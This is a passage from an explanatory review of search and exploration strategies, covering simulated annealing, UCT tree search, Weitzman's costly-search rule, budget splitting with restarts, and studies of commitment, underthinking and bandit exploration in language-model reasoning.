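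*Hill climbing* does this by assuming that good candidates have good neighbours. The solver starts somewhere, moves to the best neighbouring candidate if it beats the present one, and repeats until no neighbour is better. On a smooth landscape with one peak this finds the top. On a rugged one, with many peaks, it finds whichever peak is uphill from the start. Here is a small landscape, in which a step moves one position left or right:

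| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

A climber who starts at positions 1 to 4 ends at the local optimum of 7, and one who starts anywhere else ends at 12. Random restarts help a great deal here, since three climbs all miss the higher peak only 0.4³ of the time, or about 6%.

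*Simulated annealing* instead lets a single climber sometimes move downhill. The climber picks a neighbour at random and always moves there if the score is at least as good. If the score is worse by d, the climber moves with probability exp(−d/T), where T is a temperature that falls during the run. Getting from the peak of 7 to the other side requires accepting a drop of 3 and then a drop of 2. The chance of accepting both in a row is exp(−5/T), which is 37% at T = 5, 0.7% at T = 1 and about one in 22,000 at T = 0.5. Going back from the peak of 12 is much rarer because it requires dropping 10 points in all. If T stays at 1 for long enough, the climber spends e⁵, or about 148, times as long at the 12 as at the 7. The climber explores while the temperature is high, and the search becomes nearly greedy as it falls.

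Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi introduced simulated annealing in a 1983 *Science* article, which the lecture slides *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing* reprint in part. In one test, they used it to find a travelling salesman's route through cities grouped in nine clusters. At a temperature of 1.2, the paths inside the clusters were still random, but long jumps between clusters were becoming rare. Below 0.4, the long jumps stopped changing while the paths inside the clusters kept improving. The search settled the broad route before the details without being programmed to distinguish them.

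In 1988 Hajek proved, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, how slowly the temperature must fall. A schedule T = c/ln(1 + t), where t is the number of steps so far, leads to the best answer with a probability approaching 1 exactly when c is at least the depth of the deepest trap, which is 5 in the example. With c = 5, the chance of escape at step t is about 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the climber eventually gets out. With c = 2.5, the chance is about 1/t², whose sum is finite, so the climber may stay on the 7 for ever.

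This guarantee has little practical value. With c = 5, the temperature takes about 22,000 steps to fall to 0.5, while the landscape has only ten positions. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out in *Simulated Annealing* that this kind of theory cannot show that annealing beats checking every candidate. They also found no convincing theoretical argument for lowering the temperature rather than keeping it fixed.

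The case for annealing is stronger on problems made of many parts. Suppose a problem consists of 20 independent copies of the landscape above, and the score is their sum. A restarted hill climber succeeds only if all 20 starting positions are on the right side, which happens in about one restart in 27,000. Annealing can repair one part and keep the others. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis describe an example of this kind, also due to Hajek, in which the time annealing needs grows only polynomially with the number of parts if the temperature is well chosen. Restarted local search does worse on it.

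Simulated annealing has a mixed record on practical problems. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis summarize tests by Johnson and colleagues in which annealing consistently beat repeated local improvement on the travelling salesman problem but consistently lost to the Lin–Kernighan method, which decides at each step how many links of the route to rearrange. On that problem, a better choice of which small changes to consider helped more than accepting some that made the route longer.

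### Tree search with UCT

Many answers are built one step at a time, like a proof or a line of play in chess. The possible steps form a tree, with the empty answer at its root and finished answers at its leaves. Every early step commits the solver to a whole branch, so the solver must decide which branches deserve more attempts.

In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed treating every point in the tree as its own bandit problem, with the possible next steps as the arms. Their algorithm is called UCT, for "UCB applied to trees". It runs many episodes, each of which goes from the root to an end. At a point s, an episode takes the step a with the highest value of

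Q(s, a) + 2C √(ln N(s) / N(s, a)).

Q(s, a) is the average payoff of earlier episodes that took step a at s, N(s) is the number of episodes through s, and N(s, a) is how many of them took a. If C is 1/√2, this is the UCB1 index. When an episode ends, the program uses its payoff to update the average of every step along its path. When time runs out, the program plays whichever first step has the best average.

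UCB1 assumes that each option's average payoff stays fixed, but in tree search the average payoff of a step drifts as later episodes choose better continuations. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, despite this drift, UCT's probability of choosing the wrong first step goes to zero as the number of episodes grows. In their experiments on random game trees, the number of episodes needed grew roughly like B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves at each point and D is the depth. For two moves and a depth of 20, that is on the order of a thousand episodes, in a tree with about a million leaves.

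*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007), however, constructs a tree on which UCT can take extremely long to find the best answer. At each point the solver can stop or continue. In a tree of depth 20, stopping at once gives a reward of 0.95, stopping after one step gives 0.90, and so on down to 0 after nineteen steps. Continuing all twenty times gives 1. Every step towards the best answer therefore looks like a mistake until the last one. Some real tasks are a little like this, such as rewriting a program in a way that makes it slower until the rewrite is complete.

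Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an oversight in the original proof, and their version shows where the delay comes from. Let m_d be the number of episodes that have continued at least d times before the first one that reaches the end. On that successful episode, UCT must have preferred continuing at every point, although everything it had seen there paid at least 1/D less than stopping. The exploration bonus had to make up the difference:

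√(2 ln m_(d−1) / m_d) ≥ 1/D, and so m_(d−1) ≥ exp(m_d / 2D²).

Continuing must also have had no more episodes than stopping, since otherwise its bonus would have been smaller. This means m_(d−1) is at least 2m_d. For D = 20, repeated doubling from a single visit to the last point gives m_6 ≥ 8,192. For smaller d the exponential bound is stronger, and it gives m_5 ≥ 28,000, m_4 ≥ 1.6 × 10¹⁵, and an m_3 with more than 800 billion digits. Checking every path in the tree would take about a million episodes.

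Coquelin and Munos call UCT too "optimistic" because the bonus it adds to a branch's average can be too small to reach the branch's true value. The bonus allows for chance errors in the average, but here the average is low because the episodes behind it stopped too early. They show that much larger bonuses near the root solve this problem, but the search then divides its effort almost evenly between the first steps for a time that grows exponentially with depth, even if one branch contains only zeros and the other only ones.

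Orseau and Munos extended the result to the search used in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, and its successors. This search uses the bonus c√N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1), which grows faster than UCT's when a step goes untried. With c = 2 and a depth of 20, the delay is still at least 2²⁵⁶ episodes, or about 10⁷⁷. This assumes that the neural network rates both steps as equally promising. In a real game, the network's ratings guide the search, and good ratings could cut the delay enormously.

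The proofs concern worst cases, and *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) argues that they do not explain why UCT plays Go well with a limited number of episodes. They do explain why success in Go does not guarantee success on trees where good answers lie behind steps that look bad. Orseau and Munos also note that a search can easily avoid the simplest version of the trap by never visiting the same ending twice. With that rule, the bound holds only if stopping leads into further branches that all give the same reward.

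A second criticism of UCT concerns its goal of keeping cumulative regret low during the search. Computer Go motivated Bubeck and colleagues' work on simple regret. Simulating a bad move takes no more computing time than simulating a good one, so a program doesn't need to keep its regret low while it is only running simulations. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman likewise argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best choice for a program that deliberates about its current position and then acts.

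### Weitzman's rule for costly search

So far, the solver has had a fixed budget and used all of it. Often, though, it can stop at any time and keep what is left. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a simplified version of this problem in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979). A searcher faces several closed boxes. Box i costs c_i to open and holds a prize X_i, whose probability distribution she knows. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, but she keeps only the best prize found.

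Imagine that the searcher already holds a sure prize z and is considering one box. Opening it gives her −c + E[max(X, z)], since she can always fall back on z. She is indifferent when this equals z, that is, when

c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

The z that solves this equation is the box's *reservation value*. Like the Gittins index, it is the sure reward that is exactly as attractive as trying the uncertain option. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to open the box with the highest reservation value first, and to stop once the best prize found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box.

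Let every box cost 1. Box A holds 0 or 10 at even odds, and box B holds 6 or 7 at even odds. For A, the equation is 1 = 0.5 × (10 − z), so z = 8. For B, both prizes exceed z, so 1 = 6.5 − z and z = 5.5. The rule opens A first, although its average prize is 5 and B's is 6.5. If A holds 10, the searcher stops. If it is empty, she opens B. On average she ends up with

−1 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (6.5 − 1) = 6.75.

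If she opens B first, she finds 6 or 7. Both are below 8, so she should open A in either case. That order gives 6.25, because she always pays to open both boxes. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) gives the same intuition for its own example, where the searcher opens the less attractive-looking box first because opening the other one first would not change what she does next.

The size of a box's bad outcomes does not affect its place in the queue. If A's bad outcome were 4 instead of 0, its reservation value would still be 8. So among boxes with similar averages, those with more spread-out outcomes come first. Weitzman's example is a research department choosing between two technologies. One saves 100 or 55 with equal chances. The other has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. It also costs more to develop and takes twice as long. The riskier technology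 should still come first, but only narrowly, with a reservation value of 56.3 against 55.9.

If every box that isn't empty holds the same prize, as when several methods might prove the same theorem, the rule becomes simpler, and the searcher should start with the box that has the highest chance of success per unit of time or money. A method that has a 20% chance of working and takes an hour comes before one that has a 50% chance and takes four hours.

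Weitzman warned that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions. The boxes must be independent, so that opening one teaches nothing about the others, and there must be no deadline. If the searcher in the example could open only one box, she should choose B, which is worth 5.5 against 4 for A. She must also open a box before taking its prize. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora’s box*, showed that dropping this last condition can change both the order of opening and when to stop. In the example, the searcher could then take B unopened if A disappoints, which saves the cost of opening it and raises her average to 7.25. The largest gap between the model and ordinary problem solving is probably that a solver rarely knows the distributions. A solver who underestimates how good an untried approach could be will stop too soon even when following the rule perfectly.

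### When restarts help

A solver with a fixed budget can spend it on one long run or divide it among several fresh ones. Write q(x) for the chance that a single run with budget x succeeds. If the solver makes p independent runs with x/p each, and can tell a success when it appears, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p. Splitting therefore helps exactly when

1 − (1 − q(x/p))^p > q(x).

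In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) split language models' budgets in this way and analysed the case q(x) = c x^α, where α is between 0 and 1 and x is a fraction of the full budget. This curve has diminishing returns, so the first tenth of a run adds more than the last tenth.

Suppose a run given a fraction x of the budget succeeds with probability q(x). If q(x) = 0.2√x, one full run succeeds 20% of the time, while four independent quarter-budget runs, each with a 10% chance, produce at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. If q(x) = 0.95√x, each quarter-budget run succeeds 47.5% of the time, and splitting the budget lowers the overall chance of success from 95% to about 92%.

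The general result follows from one substitution. Let y = q(x/p) be the chance of a short run. Under the power law the long run's chance is p^α y, so splitting helps when

h(y) = 1 − (1 − y)^p − p^α y

is positive. At y = 0 this is zero, and its slope there is p − p^α, which is positive because α is below 1. The slope falls steadily as y grows, so h rises, turns and crosses zero once. Below the crossing point splitting helps, and above it splitting hurts. For four runs and a square-root curve, the crossing lies at y ≈ 0.456, where a single long run succeeds about 91% of the time. On any task with a square-root curve, four restarts therefore help if the long run succeeds less often than that.

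The power law cannot hold for very short runs. The formula 0.2√x predicts that if a thousand runs each get a thousandth of the budget, at least one will succeed 99.8% of the time, even if no run is long enough to write down the answer. A real curve usually starts flat, because a run needs some minimum length to have a chance of succeeding.

Where the curve is convex from zero, so each extra bit of budget raises the chance of success by more than the last, splitting the budget across runs never helps. A run with budget x/p has at most 1/p of the full run's chance of success. The chance that at least one of p such runs succeeds is at most p times the chance of each, so it cannot exceed q(x). If q(x) = 0.2x² and the full budget is x = 1, one full run succeeds 20% of the time, while at least one of four quarter-length runs succeeds only about 5% of the time.

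Most tasks probably combine the two shapes, with a slow start and diminishing returns later. The table uses invented success rates that follow this pattern and a total of eight hours.

| Length of each run | Chance that one run succeeds | Number of runs | Chance that at least one succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 1% | 8 | 8% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 4 | 34% |
| 4 hours | 18% | 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 25% | 1 | 25% |

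The best length b maximizes −ln(1 − q(b))/b, the hourly rate at which the chance of total failure shrinks. This length does not depend on the total budget, apart from rounding, so a solver with twice as many hours should make twice as many two-hour runs.

In principle, a single run with the whole budget can do at least as well as several short runs that split it, because it could make every query they make. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove this for their own search tasks. If splitting the budget still improves a system's results, its long runs were using the budget badly. This counts as over-exploitation only if the long runs neglected alternatives. Restarts would also help a run that deteriorates for another reason, such as losing track of a long record.

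## Commitment inside a single chain of thought

A language model may use a long chain of thought poorly because each token depends on the text before it, which can keep the model on its first idea. Suppose a model starts a counting problem with a proof by induction 70% of the time and with a direct count 30% of the time. Once it has written "We argue by induction", it is far more likely to state a base case next than to start a direct count. To switch, it has to write something improbable, such as "Alternatively, count the cases". If it has a 1% chance of doing so after each of the next 50 sentences, it will try the direct count in about 40% of the chains that began with induction. The chance of switching may also shrink as the chain grows, because each sentence of the induction makes another one more likely.

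A few tokens can therefore matter a great deal. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (Ling, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a larger model chose only the first token of each reasoning step, such as "Wait" or "So", and a smaller model wrote the rest. The larger model supplied 2.9% of the output, and average accuracy rose by 6.2%. Ling and colleagues conclude that the smaller model's main weakness is choosing a direction. But the larger model also read the text so far, and a "Wait" after a mistaken step signals an error to the smaller model, so some of the gain may come from catching errors. Choosing these words at random lowered the accuracy of two small models by 3 to 4 percentage points, so variety alone did not help.

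### The hypothesis lock-in model

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) presents an extreme model of commitment called "hypothesis lock-in". A language model first draws a hypothesis h₀, which is wrong with probability ε. It then writes its reasoning, with each token depending on h₀ and the text so far, and gives an answer and a confidence. Tokens that support h₀ are more likely than tokens that contradict it, so the chain becomes more consistent with h₀ as it grows, and the stated confidence rises with that consistency. But the answer is right only if h₀ was right, so accuracy stays at 1 − ε however long the model reasons.

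To test this, Hiremath and Hiremath gave 47 trick questions to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. In one, a frog climbs 3 metres up a 10-metre wall each day and slides back 2 metres each night. The frog reaches the top on day 8, but the tempting answer is day 10. The researchers prompted the model for four different amounts of reasoning and had it answer every question three times at each amount.

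| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 95% |
| Two or three sentences | 73% | 98% |
| Step by step | 65% | 99% |
| Several approaches, with checking | 74% | 98% |

Accuracy rose by 28 points from 46%, where strict lock-in would have kept it, and the gap between confidence and accuracy halved. The drop from 73% to 65% fits lock-in better, but it is small enough to be chance. The model did give the same wrong answer about one syllogism with no reasoning and with brief reasoning, with full confidence both times. Only 42% of all responses contained both a usable answer and a confidence number, and the model may have left out the number more often when it was unsure.

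Hiremath and Hiremath's main result concerns calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy within bands of confidence. This average can never be smaller than the overall gap, yet for the longest reasoning they report a calibration error of 1.5 points and an overall gap of 24.5. The two figures cannot describe the same responses, so the calibration results are not usable evidence for lock-in. Hiremath and Hiremath also call their model stylized and accept that real models revise their first hypotheses.

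*TuringSpace* (2026) gives better evidence that wrong first ideas persist. It tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from bots. The models formed wrong beliefs about a puzzle early, and more than four fifths of their reasoning built on them. They switched to the correct belief in only 6.5% of attempts, almost always after the screen showed that the puzzle could no longer be solved. Longer reasoning tended to add invented evidence for the mistake. In 19.8% of the failed attempts, the model worked out all or most of the correct solution, with some support for it, but usually went back to its first belief. More exploration would not have been enough in these attempts, because the model had already found the better answer.

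### When a preferred action stops changing

These results concern final answers or wrong beliefs. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted a model's reasoning to see when a preference forms. The model, gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released with open weights in 2025, moved through a 9 × 9 text grid where it had to collect a key, pass a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, it saw the current grid but not its earlier moves, and wrote a chain of thought.

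Okcu and colleagues cut each chain at up to 80 points. At each cut, they added a fixed phrase that forced an immediate answer and recorded the probabilities of the four possible moves. The *commitment point* is the earliest cut after which the most probable move never changes. The data cover 1,276 decisions from 95 trips through the grid.

The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the chain. Before it, the model's preferred move changed six times on average. The chance of a change from one cut to the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the chain to 1.9% in the last tenth. The move that the model eventually made had an average probability of 35% over the first tenth and 92% over the final quarter. In 753 decisions, Okcu and colleagues could also identify a sentence where the model committed to the move. In all but one of these, the measured preference had settled before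 that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens.

Six changes of mind are hard to reconcile with strict lock-in on a first hypothesis, but the same study supports the weaker claim that earlier text steers later choices. When Okcu and colleagues inserted a sentence asserting that the second-most-probable move was correct, the model's preference switched to that move every time if the eventual move had a probability below 70%. If that probability was at least 95%, the preference still switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. One sentence can therefore redirect the chain at almost any stage, though less easily once a preference is strong. However, the experimenters wrote these sentences, and the model may rarely write one like them by itself.

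### Settling early as an error or as normal deliberation

When a model settles on an answer halfway through a chain of thought, some of the remaining half may be useful checking rather than waste or a defense of its first idea. Every chain that ends in an answer has a last change of preference, so its presence alone does not show that the model committed too early. Commitment also came later in longer chains, 32% of the way through in the shortest quarter of chains and 60% in the longest, as one would expect if the model deliberated longer on harder decisions. Settling can also be the right policy, as it is for a bandit player once no further result could change the choice.

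Before the commitment point, about 68% of the sentences described the grid and 25% worked on solving the problem. After it, the share working on the solution rose to 45%. The model often had a stable preference before it had written out most of the working. It may have made a good guess and then checked it, or made a guess and then justified it.

More deliberation did not reliably improve the choice either. In a smaller sample, Okcu and colleagues asked the model six questions about its surroundings at each cut, such as whether there was a wall to its left. Of 682 changes in the preferred move, 161 went from a best move to a worse one, and 66 of those happened even though all six answers stayed correct.

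Other studies also find harm both from stopping too early and from continuing too long. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that most methods for cutting reasoning short on gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B failed mainly by stopping too soon, although some chains went past a correct answer and never recovered it. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) uses the term "detour success" for chains that lose the right answer and later recover it. Because such recoveries happen, a single wrong turn late in a chain is weak evidence of a bad policy.

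*AbductionBench* (2026) tested eight models on finding the best explanation for a set of observations. On average, observations came in the first fifth of the chain, doubt and backtracking peaked near the middle, and the correct hypothesis appeared most often in the last fifth. Wrong chains had more doubt and backtracking around the middle than correct ones. Committing late therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, though hard questions probably cause both the hesitation and the mistakes.

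*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sensibly proposes that early commitment does harm when several solution paths are plausible and the evidence does not yet favour one of them. When only one path is plausible, keeping alternatives open mostly adds computation. Choosing a move in a small grid often involves only one plausible path, so a median of 49% there is weak evidence about how soon a model should settle on a way to prove a theorem.

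### How a chain can learn from its failed attempts

A chain of thought also has an advantage over a restart, because it can use its own failures. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) examines when this advantage is real. It studies *in-context search*, where a model makes an attempt, criticizes it and tries again, with all earlier attempts still in its context. Its theory has three parts.

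The base model's *prior* is the probability it gives each possible attempt before it has seen any failures. An attempt is a sequence of steps y₁, …, yₙ, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If every step has a 50% chance of being right, a 20-step attempt succeeds about once in a million tries. Each independent restart has the same odds.

The second is *reflection*. After each failed attempt, the model names one step as wrong. The third is *reweighting*, which makes that step less likely in later attempts. If h is the text leading up to a step a, the new score of the step is

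ℓ(a) = ℓ₀(a) − η × n(h, a),

where ℓ₀ is its original score, n(h, a) is the number of times reflection has marked it as wrong at that place, and η is the strength of each mark. Every mark divides the step's odds by e^η.

A small tree shows why the position of the mark matters. Suppose an attempt consists of three choices between left and right, and only right, left, right succeeds. Suppose also that reflection always finds the first wrong step and that one mark is enough to rule that step out.

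| Attempt | Path | First wrong step | Paths ruled out | Paths left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | left, left, left | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | right, right, left | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | right, left, left | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | right, left, right | none | | |

Marking the first step removes half of the tree. With 20 two-way choices there are about a million paths, but an attempt can first leave the correct path at only 20 points, so the search fails at most 20 times.

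Now suppose reflection marks only the last step. After left, left, left fails, the model will choose right the next time it has gone left twice, but it is still equally likely to go left or right at the first step because no mark applies there. Wolf and colleagues prove this more generally. If reflection finds errors only in the second half of an n-step attempt until it has eliminated all of them, and each wrong beginning has at least two continuations, then the chance of a correct first step stays exactly the same for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, or 1,024 attempts when n is 20.

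The proof assumes that marks have only local effects. A solver might instead lower the odds of "left" after every failure that began with it, much as UCT updates every step along a path. This would hardly help in the 20-step tree, where an attempt that starts correctly still succeeds only once in 524,288 tries. A failure is therefore almost no evidence against the first step.

Praising steps is riskier than criticizing them. If two steps start with equal odds and reflection mistakenly adds 1 to the score of the wrong one, the chance of choosing the right one falls from 50% to 27%. Wolf and colleagues prove that raising the score of a wrong step that follows a correct beginning always lowers the chance of success. They argue that a model can rarely confirm that a step is right before solving the problem. Hypothesis lock-in is an example of this mistake, since each sentence that builds on a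 wrong first idea makes the model more likely to keep that idea.

Their main theorem does not require perfect reflection. With probability at least 1 − δ, the search finds a correct solution within

T = Õ( nWm + (nW / (pη)) × ln(1/γ) + (1/p²) × ln(1/δ) )

attempts, where the symbol Õ hides smaller logarithmic factors. Here n is the largest number of steps, W is the largest number of options at each step, and γ is the least probability that the base model gives to a correct next step. After m failures that share the same first mistake, reflection must name that mistake with probability at least p. The bound grows roughly in proportion to n, while the number of independent attempts can grow exponentially with n.

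The term ln(1/γ) comes from the repeated marks. If the right step starts with a 1% chance and a single wrong step has the other 99%, five marks of strength 1 make the right step more likely than the wrong one. Independent attempts would take about 100 tries to find the right step once. Criticism can't help if γ is zero, because the model never proposes the right step. If reflection may find a mistake up to Δ steps late, the theorem's bound on the number of attempts grows exponentially with Δ.

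The practical value of the theorem therefore depends on whether real models find their early mistakes. Wolf and colleagues inserted single errors into simple arithmetic and equation-solving chains and asked a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to identify the first wrong step. It often did so correctly but sometimes named a later step. The evidence from longer reasoning is less encouraging. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined chains from Qwen3-8B on logic grids, planning problems and the 24 Game, where the player combines numbers to make 24. On each task, the model's own checks caught fewer than a third of the steps that did not follow from its earlier results. The theorem allows a low p, though it then requires more attempts, but only if the chance of finding a repeated mistake does not approach zero as problems get longer.

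The theorem also assumes that the model never resumes from a point it has already marked as wrong. Wolf and colleagues found that real reasoning models do return to such points and loop, and that this accounts for many of their failures.

A test on real problems used AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's chains were cut about every 1,000 tokens, and the pass rate at each cut was the estimated share of continuations that would succeed. In successful chains, this rate usually climbed towards 100% in several separate gains, with some reversals. In unsuccessful chains, it stayed low and fluctuated. When the model corrected itself in a successful chain, the pass rate usually changed little, sometimes fell, and occasionally rose a lot.

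This pattern fits the theory, but many other theories would also predict it. A chain that ends with the right answer must have a high pass rate near its end, however it got there. The self-corrections are more informative because they show that revising can hurt a small model even in chains that reach the right answer.

### Underthinking

A model can also leave a good line of reasoning too soon. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, which studies two early open reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1. On average, wrong answers used 3.25 times as many tokens as correct ones and contained about five times as many switches between lines of reasoning. The correlation alone is weak evidence that switching causes errors, because a model that cannot solve a problem will also try many approaches.

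To separate these cases, Wang and colleagues used one language model to divide each answer into "thoughts" and two others to judge whether each thought could lead to the right answer. They measure underthinking in the N wrong answers as

ξ = (1/N) × Σ (1 − T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the length of wrong answer i in tokens and T̂ᵢ is the length up to the end of its first correct thought. An answer with no correct thought scores zero. In one example, the first thought was correct and ended at token 411 of 7,681, which gives 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. On AIME 2024 problems, the average was 65% for QwQ-32B-Preview and 37% for DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions the order was reversed, at 48% and 59%.

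The judges found at least one correct thought in more than 70% of the wrong answers, but they also wrongly approved 18% of incorrect thoughts in a test. If their errors were independent, they would have an 87% chance of approving at least one thought in an answer whose ten thoughts were all incorrect. Errors on the same problem are probably related, which lowers that chance, but they could still account for much of the 70%.

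An intervention by Wang and colleagues gives stronger evidence. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, they subtracted 3 from the scores of words that introduce a switch, such as "alternatively", which cut the odds of those words about twentyfold.

| Model and test | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 problems | 83.1% | 83.7% |
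| QwQ-32B-Preview, graduate-level science | 57.6% | 59.1% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% |

Less switching helped every time, so these models were probably exploring too much within their chains. The gains were mostly small. In DeepSeek-R1, the penalty removed more than half of the switching words but raised accuracy by only one percentage point, which suggests that most of the switches had done little harm. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

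Li and colleagues re-examined underthinking in Qwen3-8B using puzzles that let a program check whether a line of reasoning could still have succeeded when the model left it. Half of the switches that began with words like "alternatively" left lines that could no longer succeed, so a penalty on those words also discourages useful backtracking. Chains that abandoned a workable line had 1.07 times the odds of a wrong answer compared with chains of the same length on the same task. These detours mainly wasted tokens, with a typical one taking up about a fifth of the chain. Matching chains by length may hide some harm to accuracy, because detours make chains longer.

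Two other mistakes were more strongly associated with wrong answers. The odds of a wrong answer were 2.9 times as high when a chain drew a conclusion that did not follow from earlier results, and about ten times as high when it committed to an answer that contradicted them. Between a sixth and a third of the failed chains had reached a complete, correct solution but left it to keep searching. Li and colleagues' underthinking labels are uncertain, since expert reviewers agreed with only 32% of them.

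### Lingering near almost-correct solutions

Some systems get stuck near a good answer without committing to it. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied *looped models*, which pass a hidden state through the same network repeatedly until it settles, then decode it into an answer. These models write no chain of thought, and some have only 7 million parameters. The researchers suggest that the same mathematics applies to models that reason in text, but their experiments did not test this.

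Researchers gave a model one problem, such as a hard Sudoku, and started it from many slightly different hidden states. On hard problems, a tiny change in the starting state could multiply the time to a solution by orders of magnitude. The slow runs lingered near *saddle points*, states that draw the system in from most directions but let it escape in a few. These states decoded into nearly correct answers, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes that ended in a dead end.

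A saddle point, unlike a local optimum, has escape directions, and the time needed to leave it depends on how many there are. Lai and colleagues trained a small model on systems of equations with 8 unknowns. Early in training, wrong answers were stable local optima, and the model moved smoothly to the nearest one and stayed there. About 150,000 training steps in, the wrong answers became saddle points, and the model began to find correct solutions by longer, less direct routes. A long delay near a wrong answer was then a sign that the model could leave it. But a run with a fixed number of loops may end before the model leaves, and restarting from a slightly different state might avoid the delay.

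## Tests of exploration in bandits and hidden environments

It is hard to judge how well a model explores in a chain of thought, because nobody knows in advance which line of reasoning is best. In a bandit problem, the experimenter sets each arm's success rate, so researchers can count how often a model tries the best arm and compare the model with UCB1, Thompson sampling or a greedy rule. Other researchers have built small environments with a hidden layout, where they also know the best possible score.

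### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023. In the main experiment, a model had 100 presses to divide among five buttons. One button gave a reward 60% of the time, and each of the others did so 40% of the time. Before each press, the prompt described the game and the results so far, and the model named a button.

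The researchers varied the prompt in five ways. It described the options as buttons or advertisements, mentioned the need to explore or left it out, and listed every past result or gave each option's average. It also asked for either one option or a probability for each, and allowed or forbade reasoning before the answer.

Their main measure was the *suffix failure*, a run in which the model never chooses the best arm again after some early round. The model, like a greedy rule stuck on the wrong arm, would probably not recover if such a run continued. The table counts runs in which the model never pressed the best button in the second half. Rewards are scaled from 0 for always pressing a worse button to 1 for always pressing the best one.

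| Player | Ignored the best button in the second half | Rounds spent on the button with the best record | Median reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCB | 2% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 62% | 0.47 |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 100% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 52% | 0.63 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt with averages | 60% | 99% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, answering with probabilities | 0% | 45% | 0.33 |
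| GPT-4, averages, hint to explore and insistence on reasoning | 0% | 69% | 0.47 |

With the basic prompt, GPT-4 got stuck about as often as the greedy rule, but it was not following that rule, since it pressed the button with the best record in only about half of the rounds. When the prompt supplied the averages, GPT-4 pressed that button 99% of the time and got stuck in 6 runs out of 10. It seems to have misread a long list of results, and to have followed the averages too closely when it was given them. Each GPT-4 row covers only ten runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

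The median rewards would have given the opposite impression, because GPT-4 with the basic prompt got stuck in half its runs and still had a higher median than UCB. Its results were bimodal: most runs either settled on the best button very quickly or hardly ever pressed it, so the median could fall among the runs that found the best button. In a longer test of 500 rounds, more than 60% of the runs got stuck, and GPT-4 earned far less on average than UCB or Thompson sampling. This is over-exploitation by the definition used here, though it came partly from GPT-4 misreading the record.

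When GPT-4 answered with probabilities, it explored too much instead, pressing all five buttons about equally often to the end and earning little. Only one prompt avoided both problems. It combined averages, a hint to explore and a repeated reminder to reason first. In a larger test with 200 presses, about 1 run in 40 got stuck with this prompt, compared with about 5 in 40 when the prompt listed the raw results instead of the averages. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a short table of averages may not exist in a more complicated task, where someone would first have to work out what to summarize.

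They also tried a test that needed fewer model calls than a full run, showing GPT-3.5 a history of 30 presses and recording only its next choice. This did not work well, because even a sound algorithm's choices depend heavily on the history. UCB chose the least-tried button 46% of the time after random presses, but 9% of the time after its own presses. A single greedy choice is therefore weak evidence of over-exploitation.

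There is evidence that poor arithmetic caused some of these failures. When Harris and Slivkins tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models had trouble naming the button with the best average, and they made more mistakes as the list of results grew and the gap between buttons shrank. On a harder task, in which the best choice depended on two numbers, a Python interpreter helped GPT-4 enough to beat GPT-5.2 without one. That experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours, instead of a few dollars and five minutes. But on a task that described the situation in words, GPT-4o with the interpreter did worst of all the set-ups, probably because an interpreter doesn't help a model that picks the wrong calculation.

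### Directed and random exploration

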